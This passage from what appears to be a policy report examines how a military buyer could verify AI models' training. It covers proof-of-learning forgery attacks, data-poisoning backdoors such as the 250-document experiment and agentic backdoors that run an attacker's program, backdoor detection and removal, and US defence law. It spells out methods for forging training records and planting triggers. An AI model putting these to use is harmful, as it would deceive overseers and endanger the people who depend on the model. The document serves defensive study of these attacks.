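Suppose a model had a single weight that started at 0.1 and ended at 0.9, and the verifier tolerated an error of 0.01. A forger who has only the final weight can invent 99 checkpoints in between, each 0.008 from the next, and record a learning rate so close to zero that training barely moves the weight. When the verifier repeats a segment, the result misses the next checkpoint by about 0.008, which is within the tolerance. Every segment passes although the forger has trained nothing, so he can claim the model was trained on any data.

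Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out this attack on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The forged proofs passed even when the verifier repeated every training segment. Forging each checkpoint took less computation than running the model once on one batch.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack that altered the training images instead of the learning rate. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but they were chosen so that training on the images hardly moved the weights. To pass the test of the starting weights, Zhang, Liu and colleagues drew random numbers from the correct distribution, then put the largest where the final model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The resulting starting weights look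 random but are close to the final weights.

Because the forger had to alter the images, each forged step took about 31 times as much computation as an honest one. But the forger could make up for this by claiming a much shorter training run. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the forgery passed and took less time than honest training when the forger claimed between 1,000 and 4,000 steps instead of 78,000. It still took less time when the forger used a slower GPU than the honest trainer.

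Fang and colleagues found that this attack needs widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that the forger could choose the spacing. When Fang and colleagues reduced both the spacing and the tolerance by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the attack failed. The verifier should therefore set the spacing before training begins.

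They also exploited the rule for choosing segments. If the verifier repeats the five largest changes in each epoch, a forger can compute five large, genuine changes and invent everything between them, and the verifier will repeat only the genuine ones. Choosing segments at random prevents this, provided the trainer hands over signed checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will repeat.

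To counter the near-zero learning rate attack, Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the weight change. In the one-weight example, the verifier's own change is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the error of 0.008 fails the check. They report that this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones, which would require a better theory of how training noise behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a proof-of-learning that resists attack and works for large models as an unsolved problem.

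### Testing whether a model has fitted the reported data

Proof-of-learning defines a successful forgery as one that takes less computation than training. That definition suits a thief who wants to avoid the work of training, but a contractor who wants to hide poisoned data may be willing to do more. He can train on the bad data and then use as much computation again to produce a false record.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. The trainer should be unable to find a second dataset that appears to have produced the same weights, even with far more computation than the original run used. They offer a set of tests for this, but no mathematical guarantee.

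One measure takes away the contractor's choice of starting weights and data order. Before training, the contractor hashes every example, combines the digests with a 32-bit number of its own, and hashes the result to get a random seed that determines both. Changing one bit of one image would give a completely different order, so the contractor cannot swap the dataset afterwards and keep the same checkpoints. It also can't design images to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when each image is used.

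The trainer can still try about four billion values of the 32-bit number, but this gives much less freedom than choosing the random numbers directly. Choosing them directly is how a trainer could plant the undetectable backdoors described earlier, so the measure should make that harder. The measure does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist before training starts.

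A separate test relies on a model temporarily fitting the examples it has just seen. Suppose that at checkpoint 6 the model's average error is 3.2 both on held-out text and on the text reported for segment 7. At checkpoint 7 its error is 3.1 on the reported text and still 3.2 on the held-out text. The model probably trained on the reported text between the two checkpoints. If the two errors had stayed equal, the verifier would have reason to suspect that the trainer had invented the checkpoint.

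Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained in 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. Testing 1% of the data in each segment would require about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any segments the verifier repeats.

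They then simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

| What the trainer did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one training run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no sign that the model had fitted the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints by averaging two sets of weights | No sign that the model had fitted the reported data |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the reported data | Too many reported examples that the model had not fitted |
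| Added unreported data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, and a mismatch when the verifier repeated the segment |

The fitting test itself missed the unreported data, because a verifier cannot test text it has never seen. Even the smallest addition in these experiments, program code equal to 5% of one segment, was about 25 million tokens. A thousand poisoned documents of 500 tokens each would total 500,000 tokens, a fiftieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss small additions and cannot yet find backdoors that a trainer has inserted.

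All their experiments used language models. They warn that the fitting test may need changes for image models, which often train on the same pictures for many epochs, so it may not work unchanged on the drone's detector.

### How many segments to repeat

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *q* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*q*, the formula used earlier for sampling a model's outputs. For a run of 10,000 segments:

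| False segments | Chance if 100 repeated | Chance if 300 repeated | Chance if 1,000 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

As with outputs, sampling is much better at finding widespread cheating than a single instance. If a contractor put all the poisoned data into one of 10,000 training segments, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is close to training the model again.

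The table also assumes that every false segment fails when the verifier repeats it. If the tolerance lets half of the false segments pass, the 63% in the first row falls to 39%.

Repeating 100 segments takes 1% of the computation used in the original training. If the language model took 1,000 GPUs 30 days to train, a verifier with 100 similar GPUs could repeat those segments in three days. A verifier with unsuitable hardware might not be able to repeat them at all. Choi and colleagues suggest exploring a workaround in which the trainer repeats a chosen segment and saves more checkpoints within it. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter segments, and the two would repeat the process until the remaining segment was short enough for the verifier to check.

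### Removing the tolerance

If two computers could produce exactly the same weights when repeating the same training, the verifier would not need a tolerance that forgers could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to make this possible in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). "Optimistic" means that the customer accepts the trained model unless an auditor repeats the training and disputes the result.

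The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round. If one GPU gets 0.1234267 and another gets 0.1234269, both round to 0.1234. But nearly equal results can still round differently near a boundary, as when 0.1234499 becomes 0.1234 and 0.1234501 becomes 0.1235. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50 and GPT-2.

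The two sides can then compare digests of their checkpoints instead of measuring distances. If the final digests differ, the auditor can compare the middle checkpoints to find which half of the run contains the first difference, and then divide that half again. Fourteen comparisons are enough to find the first wrong segment among 10,000.

Repeating a training run exactly can expose a single unreported example that changed the weights, which checking only a sample of the run would probably miss. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run to be sure of finding it, and the extra digits and rounding needed for exact repetition slow training. That may be reasonable for a detector with 25 million weights, but for a large language model the auditor would need about as much compute as the original training took.

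Later proposals try to avoid that expense or to make the trainer commit earlier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* requires the trainer to commit to the data and the course of training before it begins. In *Training Witnesses*, a program running beside the trainer produces a record that a verifier can check by sampling. The design assumes that the program may collude with the trainer, and the chance that cheating succeeds depends on how much computation goes into the record. The verifier still needs the complete starting state of the training.

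In *PoLO* (2025), the verifier does not rerun training steps on the dataset but checks a chain of watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the weights at successive stages of training. According to the paper's analysis, this avoids the attacks on repeated segments, but the paper did not test this by experiment. Rerunning steps on the dataset is the most useful part of the check for a military that wants to know what data a contractor used, so the method is better suited to disputes over ownership.

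Work on repeating and checking training has continued with *OVIG* (2026), an optimistic method that uses gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights), and *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training integrity. Both cite Fang and colleagues' attacks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A trainer can also prove the training mathematically, as zkLLM and similar systems do for a model's output. The trainer commits to the dataset and the final weights, then proves that the stated training procedure leads from one to the other. The verifier can check this proof without the data or the weights, and without repeating any training steps.

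*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that researchers considered cryptographic proof of training impractical for large networks until very recently. Most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues introduced Kaizen, which they used to prove the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. They reported that proving each step on a batch of 16 images took about 15 minutes. At that speed, the 78,000 steps that Jia and colleagues used for ResNet-20 would take more than two years to prove. Verifying the proof takes about 0.13 seconds, however many steps the trainer took.

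The drone's detector has 2.5 times as many weights as VGG-11, so Kaizen would probably be too slow to prove its full training but might be feasible for a short round of fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for large language models. Its developers say they will release the code after peer review, which would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

A contractor can use such a proof to answer questions about the images while keeping them secret. For example, it could prove how many images in the dataset it committed to came from a particular sensor. But the proof has to reveal the training procedure, which companies often regard as a trade secret, so they might object.

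### Who could check classified training data

Every method that repeats training requires a verifier who can see the data. Jia and colleagues allow for private datasets by having the trainer publish only digests and reveal examples when the verifier asks for them. This offers limited protection because the revealed examples accumulate over epochs. In one setup that Zhang and colleagues tested, each epoch had 390 steps and the verifier repeated one 100-step segment per epoch. Each image had about a 26% chance of appearing in that segment, so after 20 epochs the verifier would have seen about 99.7% of the images. A verifier of classified training data therefore needs clearance for practically all of it.

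If the military supplied the images and will own the finished detector, its own staff are the obvious choice to run the check, because giving them access to the data and weights reveals no secrets to anyone new. They should work in a different office from the one that chose the contractor, since the people there may not want to find a problem.

A company's language model is harder to check because both the company and the military have secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would hold training data and verify how developers use it, but notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal their weights and training records. A government laboratory with cleared staff could play a similar role for the military, if the company trusted it.

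Choi and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which both sides trust a computing cluster with no outside connection. The company would give the verifier only digests beforehand, then load the data and weights onto the cluster for the check. The verifier could take away only the result. The cluster would need enough suitable hardware to repeat segments of the company's training, and both sides would have to guard it.

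The military could do the detector's final training run itself. Zhang and colleagues took about five hours to train ResNet-50, which has roughly as many weights as the detector, although their images were only 32 pixels wide. Training on full video frames would take longer, but it would require no more computation than having an auditor repeat the contractor's entire run. The contractor would supply the images, labels and code, and the military would know exactly which files its computers had used. It would still have to find out whether any of those files were poisoned.

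## Poisoned data with a clean record: the 250-document experiment

A military that did the final training run itself would know exactly which files it had used, but an enemy might have written some of them. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, and the 250 documents worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest.

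The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets.

To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when they were trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

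### Why the count matters more than the share

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two assumptions compare as follows:

| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
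| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents across model sizes, so a larger model's bigger dataset does not protect it. If the attack needed a fixed share of the dataset, larger models would be safer, because few attackers could insert the 155,000 documents required. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution.

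The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. In one test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned reports would be less than half a percent of the 20,000 that the headquarters might use to fine-tune its language model.

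A small share of poisoned text also makes the attack hard to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's general quality falls as that share grows, so an attacker who needs only 0.00016% would cause almost no general loss. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, it scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

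Reading a sample of the data doesn't help much either. If the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset average 1,000 tokens, an inspector would have to read about 3.1 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

### The limits of the experiment and what came later

The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the defence news site ExecutiveGov goes beyond the evidence when it reports that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size". Nobody has published the same experiment on a model the size of the 70-billion-weight headquarters model, for which 250 documents would be about 0.00003% of the training text, assuming 20 tokens per weight.

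Gibberish is also one of the least dangerous results. If an enemy put the trigger in a message that he expected the headquarters to summarise, the officer would get an unreadable summary. That could be harmful at a critical moment, but the officer would notice and could read the original. A false summary that looked normal would be much worse, but the experiment does not show that 250 documents could produce one.

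Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through post-training, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller test on the language-switching backdoor, training on 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia-6.9B. But the examples corrected the same kind of behaviour the backdoor produced, so a developer would need some idea of what to correct.

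A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both open questions on smaller models. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent would download and run an attacker's program. The model with 4 billion weights did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the model with 600 million weights.

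The trigger in that test was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, so the attacker would not have to plant anything on the victim's machine. On a standard set of clean prompts, the agents never issued the malicious command, and their general test scores matched those of clean models. A share of 0.1% is far more data than 250 documents, but some attacks succeeded with 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

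Some kinds of poison survive less well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text meant to make a model prefer one name over another, without a trigger. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. One possible reason backdoors survive better is that clean examples never activate them, but do correct a general preference directly.

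### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a developer collects the 250 documents from public web pages without knowing what they are. It records each address truthfully and hashes each file. The military then applies the checks described so far:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | Every digest matches and every source is true |
| Proof of training | The developer trained on exactly the stated data |
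| Signature on the weights | Valid |
| Hardware attestation | The approved weights are loaded |
| Proof of inference | The approved weights produced the gibberish |

All five results are correct. They establish which model is running and where it came from, but not whether it was poisoned. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would deliberately poison an update, whereas here the supplier is also a victim and can sign everything in good faith.

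Digests and attestation still tie test results to a particular model, but only the tests can show how it behaves. If a tester finds the backdoor in one copy, they can use the digest to identify every other machine running the same model.

### Who could place the documents

The Pravda network shows that pro-Russian publishers can put large amounts of text where AI developers may collect it. According to the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, the French government agency VIGINUM reported on the wider network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. The non-profit warned that the network's articles were probably flooding the training data of language models.

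NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The article count is 14,400 times the 250 documents in the experiment. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

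NewsGuard also found that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This is limited evidence of poisoned training, because a chatbot can also find the network's articles through a live web search.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), also describes signs that language models had absorbed the content.

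None of these investigations found a hidden trigger. The network spreads opinions and false claims openly, which is closer to the propaganda experiment than to a backdoor. But an organisation that can publish millions of articles could easily publish 250 poisoned documents as well.

For the drone's detector, the equivalent danger comes from poisoned photographs. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in images used to train a target-identification system.

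### How far lineage still helps

A record of sources would let the military exclude material from anyone it does not trust. This works well for the detector. If the military accepts only images signed by its own units and cleared contractors, a stranger cannot poison the dataset by posting photographs online. An insider could still poison it, for example by falsifying labels.

Most web pages carry no signature, so excluding unsigned sources would leave a language model with very little to learn from. A developer can block known propaganda sites instead. However, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda pages cited as sources on Wikipedia, so some of the network's claims could reach a model through a site that few developers would exclude.

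Records help more after someone discovers a trigger. At about 4 bytes per token, the 260-billion-token dataset is roughly 1 TB, so a program reading 1 GB a second could search it for the trigger in about 17 minutes. The search would quickly find a strange word in angle brackets, but would be far less useful for an ordinary phrase or file path that also appears in thousands of harmless documents. The developer must have kept the documents themselves, because nobody can search a list of digests for a word.

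Lineage shortens the response to a backdoor only after somebody has found the poisoned documents. Investigators can then trace the affected models as they would after a bad batch of images. Replacing a large language model is much harder than replacing a detector, because the military might have to withdraw every version built on the same base. While a clean replacement is trained, which might take a month on 1,000 GPUs, the headquarters would have to choose between the poisoned model, an older one and no model.

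### When no efficient test can find the backdoor

An outsider who publishes poisoned pages controls only part of the training data, while a malicious trainer controls the whole process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves two results about such a trainer, which differ in what the examiner is allowed to see.

One result shows that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that an examiner cannot detect just by submitting inputs and reading the answers. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. Only the trainer has the private key, so an examiner would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Even a billion test images would reveal no difference. Seeing a few triggered inputs would not help anyone make new ones.

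The other result holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The paper proves it for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple model on randomly chosen functions of the input, and for a type of random network with one hidden layer. The drone's detector and the headquarters language model are much deeper networks, so the proof does not cover them.

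*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody had tested the 2022 white-box method on a real architecture. It adds that the later extension to language models relies on a program-scrambling technique that is still impractical. Other researchers are trying to close the gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) examines pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not detect.

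The theorem is therefore a firm limit on testing a classifier that a military can reach only through its supplier's server. A military that holds the weights of a deep network can inspect them as well as test the network's outputs. Nobody has proved that detection is impossible for the networks it is likely to use, but no existing test guarantees detection.

The signature backdoor would also be awkward to use against a drone, because it depends on small, exact changes to the input that a camera's noise would probably destroy. An attacker who could alter the video file at a ground station could use it more easily.

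An attacker who can only poison data cannot use the theorem's signature trick. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when the rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn the rule too, given the model's weights and as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

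A defender who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, so the result does not help him discover a backdoor. It helps after an incident. If lineage records lead investigators to a few hundred poisoned documents, they might supply the examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper also covers ways to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Further training is unreliable, because a trainer can build the signature backdoor to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. It can also slow detection too much for the drone, which is allowed 33 ms per frame. Running its 30 ms detector on five noisy copies of each frame and combining the answers would take 150 ms.

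Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor provably, without detecting it or seeing the weights. Their methods draw on an idea called random self-reducibility, which a small example illustrates. Suppose the correct answer to any input *x* is 3*x*, counting modulo 101, and a backdoored model gives a wrong answer only when *x* is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 never submits it:

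1. The user picks a random number, say 40.
2. The user asks the model about 47 and gets 40, because 3 × 47 = 141 and 141 − 101 = 40.
3. The user asks about 40 and gets 19, because 3 × 40 = 120 and 120 − 101 = 19.
4. The user subtracts 19 from 40 and gets 21, the correct answer for 7.

The two questions look random, so they are unlikely to match the trigger. The method works because the user knows that correct answers follow a rule of this form. Goldwasser and colleagues state that their defences depend on such properties of the true labels. No comparable rule relates the pixels of different images to whether each contains a missile launcher, so the method offers little help with the detector for now.

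### How well detection works in practice

The largest public test of backdoor detection is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its teams built detectors, and government evaluators tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful.

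In a round on language models, four teams' detectors scored 1.0 on ROC-AUC, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst score fell to about the level of guessing. Not all detectors lost this much. In an earlier question-answering round, the median loss was less than 0.05. An enemy who needs one success in several attempts might well accept a less reliable backdoor.

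False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may wrongly flag these as planted triggers. Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the size of each model's weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A supplier's training settings may differ in ways nobody has adjusted for.

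Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion weights. Thirteen is a small sample, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

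When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose a military scans 100 models, one of which has a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The military should expect about five false alarms, and a flagged model would have only a 15% chance of being backdoored. The scan is still worth running because a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. These figures assume that the attacker has not designed the backdoor to evade that scanner.

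Finding the trigger itself is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to elicit the bad behaviour. None ever recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave. Ranking a list of candidate strings did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this method requires the trigger to be on the list.

A military can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this with a small draft model, which some systems already use to speed up a larger one. The draft model predicts the next words, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model starts producing text that the draft model did not predict, and the acceptance rate falls. In the main tests, where the backdoors almost always worked, *SpecGuard* missed at most 0.3% of triggered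 requests. Most false alarms came from short answers.

This check adds little delay at the headquarters if the server already uses a draft model, but it fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor. That could happen if both models trained on the same poisoned web pages, so the military should look for a draft model with a different data history. Lineage records would help identify one, even though they cannot show which pages are poisoned.

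The alarm threshold also needs testing on the headquarters' own work. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets another run-time detector to flag 5% of clean prompts and checks that rate on 50 more, so each flagged prompt changes the measured rate by two percentage points. At 5%, a headquarters that produces 500 summaries a day would have to investigate 25 false alarms.

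Removing a known backdoor remains unreliable. Reese and colleagues found that repairs could weaken a backdoor, but defenders could not be certain that nothing remained. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Their programme covered no models larger than about seven billion weights, a tenth of the size of the headquarters model.

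## What United States defence law asks for: sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 authorization act

No test can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, so a military buyer has to decide what other evidence to demand from its suppliers. The US Congress addressed this in the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy. The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

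*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for the Department of War's AI, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Department acquires. Both use the Department's older name, the Department of Defense. These sections concern the security of AI the Department keeps using, unlike the supply-chain statutes in the Anthropic litigation, which let it exclude a supplier. Neither section mentions a digest, a digital signature, an attestation or a record of data lineage.

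### Section 1512: a policy for the whole Department

Section 1512 gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a cybersecurity policy for AI into effect across the Department. The policy has to address seven kinds of attack. Signing the weights helps against two of them, model tampering and supply chain attacks. It does little about four others, which can happen even to the exact model the military approved: data leakage, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads), jailbreaks (wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions) and model extraction (copying a model by questioning it).

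The remaining kind is a model serialization attack, in which an attacker hides a program in the file that stores the weights, and the program runs when a computer loads the file. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes a campaign that put malicious models on Hugging Face and evaded the site's scanner. A signature shows who published such a file, but a careful buyer would also insist on a file format that holds only numbers.

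Another clause, which comes closer to attestation, requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect their integrity against corruption and "unauthorized manipulation". Hardware attestation and repeated hashing of the weights in memory would each be a way to meet this requirement. The word "unauthorized" makes the clause narrower than the statute that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic. If the Department had approved a model knowing that its maker had trained it to refuse certain requests, those refusals would presumably not count as unauthorized manipulation.

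Congress also wanted a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the Department secures its AI. The report must identify gaps, assess commercial tools that protect models while they run, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without authorization, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. The Department would struggle to assess those risks without a list of the models on its computers.

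### Section 1513: weights, data and contractors

Section 1513 covers any AI system that the Department acquires and the components used to develop and deploy it. For the drone's detector, these would include the weights, the source code, details of the training method, the images and labels, and the software that evaluators used to test it. Covering the test software is sensible because someone who altered it could make a bad detector pass without changing the detector.

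The framework has to deal with insiders, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft and monitoring. Congress lists data poisoning as a supply chain risk, alongside counterfeit parts. The following clauses of the two sections have the most bearing on certifying a model:

| Clause | What it covers | Techniques that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1512(b)(1) | Model tampering and supply chain attacks | Signed weights |
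| 1512(b)(4) | Standards for auditing and monitoring | Attestation, repeated hashing |
| 1513(a)(2)(C) | Counterfeit parts and data poisoning | Chip inspection, lineage records |
| 1513(a)(2)(D) | Adversarial tampering | Signed weights, attestation |
| 1513(a)(2)(F) | Continuous monitoring and incident reporting | Repeated hashing, tests in service |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Congress let the Department choose its methods. The Department could, for instance, address the poisoning clause by scanning finished models for backdoors, without tracing where the training images came from. Lineage records alone would address that clause poorly, because they cannot reveal poisoned data from a truthfully recorded source.

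Section 1513 imposes duties only on companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Department and that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. Suppose a contractor builds the headquarters language model by fine-tuning weights that another company published on Hugging Face. The base model's training data seems to fall within the definition, but the company that holds the records has no contract, so it has no duties under the section. A subcontractor that labels images has none either, unless the eventual contract rule makes contractors pass their duties down, as existing defence cybersecurity clauses do.

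The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. These systems should have protection similar to that of national security systems, for which the NSA already requires quantum-resistant signatures. The Department does not have to adopt the same rule, since the protection need only be similar, but doing so would determine which algorithm suppliers use to sign their model weights.

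The headquarters language model fits this description better than the detector, because a thief would gain more from stealing it, but an altered detector could do at least as much harm. Another paragraph makes security proportional to the risk from theft or tampering, so the Department could set strict rules for the detector as well.

Two more provisions may limit what the Department asks for. Extra requirements for highly capable AI should, where feasible, be general enough to apply to all of the Department's software. Signatures already suit ordinary software, but lineage records do not, because ordinary software has no training data. Lineage records would have to be among the AI-specific additions that Congress permits.

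The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Hashing the weights takes seconds or minutes, so requiring it should pass this test easily. A zero-knowledge proof of a full training run could take years at the speeds reported for Kaizen, which no contractor would accept.

### The route into contracts

Section 1513 directs the Secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for defence contracts, "or take other similar action" so that contractors have to follow the framework. As far as feasible, the framework should also extend existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well contractors protect certain categories of government data. The wording leaves the Department some room to choose another route, although *CMMC for AI?*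 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats both steps as mandatory.

CMMC is an awkward way to certify a model. Its assessors examine the contractor's computers and procedures, mainly to see whether outsiders could get at sensitive data. A contractor could have a secure network and still deliver a model that learned a backdoor from a public web page. An extension of CMMC to AI would also need to check the model itself.

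The Department is also rethinking CMMC. On 13 July 2026 it paused Phase 2, which would have expanded assessments by outside firms from 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, a memorandum of 3 September then directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from contracts but keep the basic cybersecurity duties. The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance was a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". The same criticism applies to hashing a model's weights only once, on delivery.

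Without outside assessors, an AI requirement under CMMC would depend largely on contractors' descriptions of their own work. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* says that some companies accepted earlier security clauses without spending the time and money needed to understand and follow them. Companies that invested early gained a competitive advantage, and the firm expects something similar with AI.

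### Deadlines and progress by December 2026

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy, section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Status update to Congress, section 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on AI security practices, section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Security framework, section 1513 | None |
| Contract rule, section 1513 | None |

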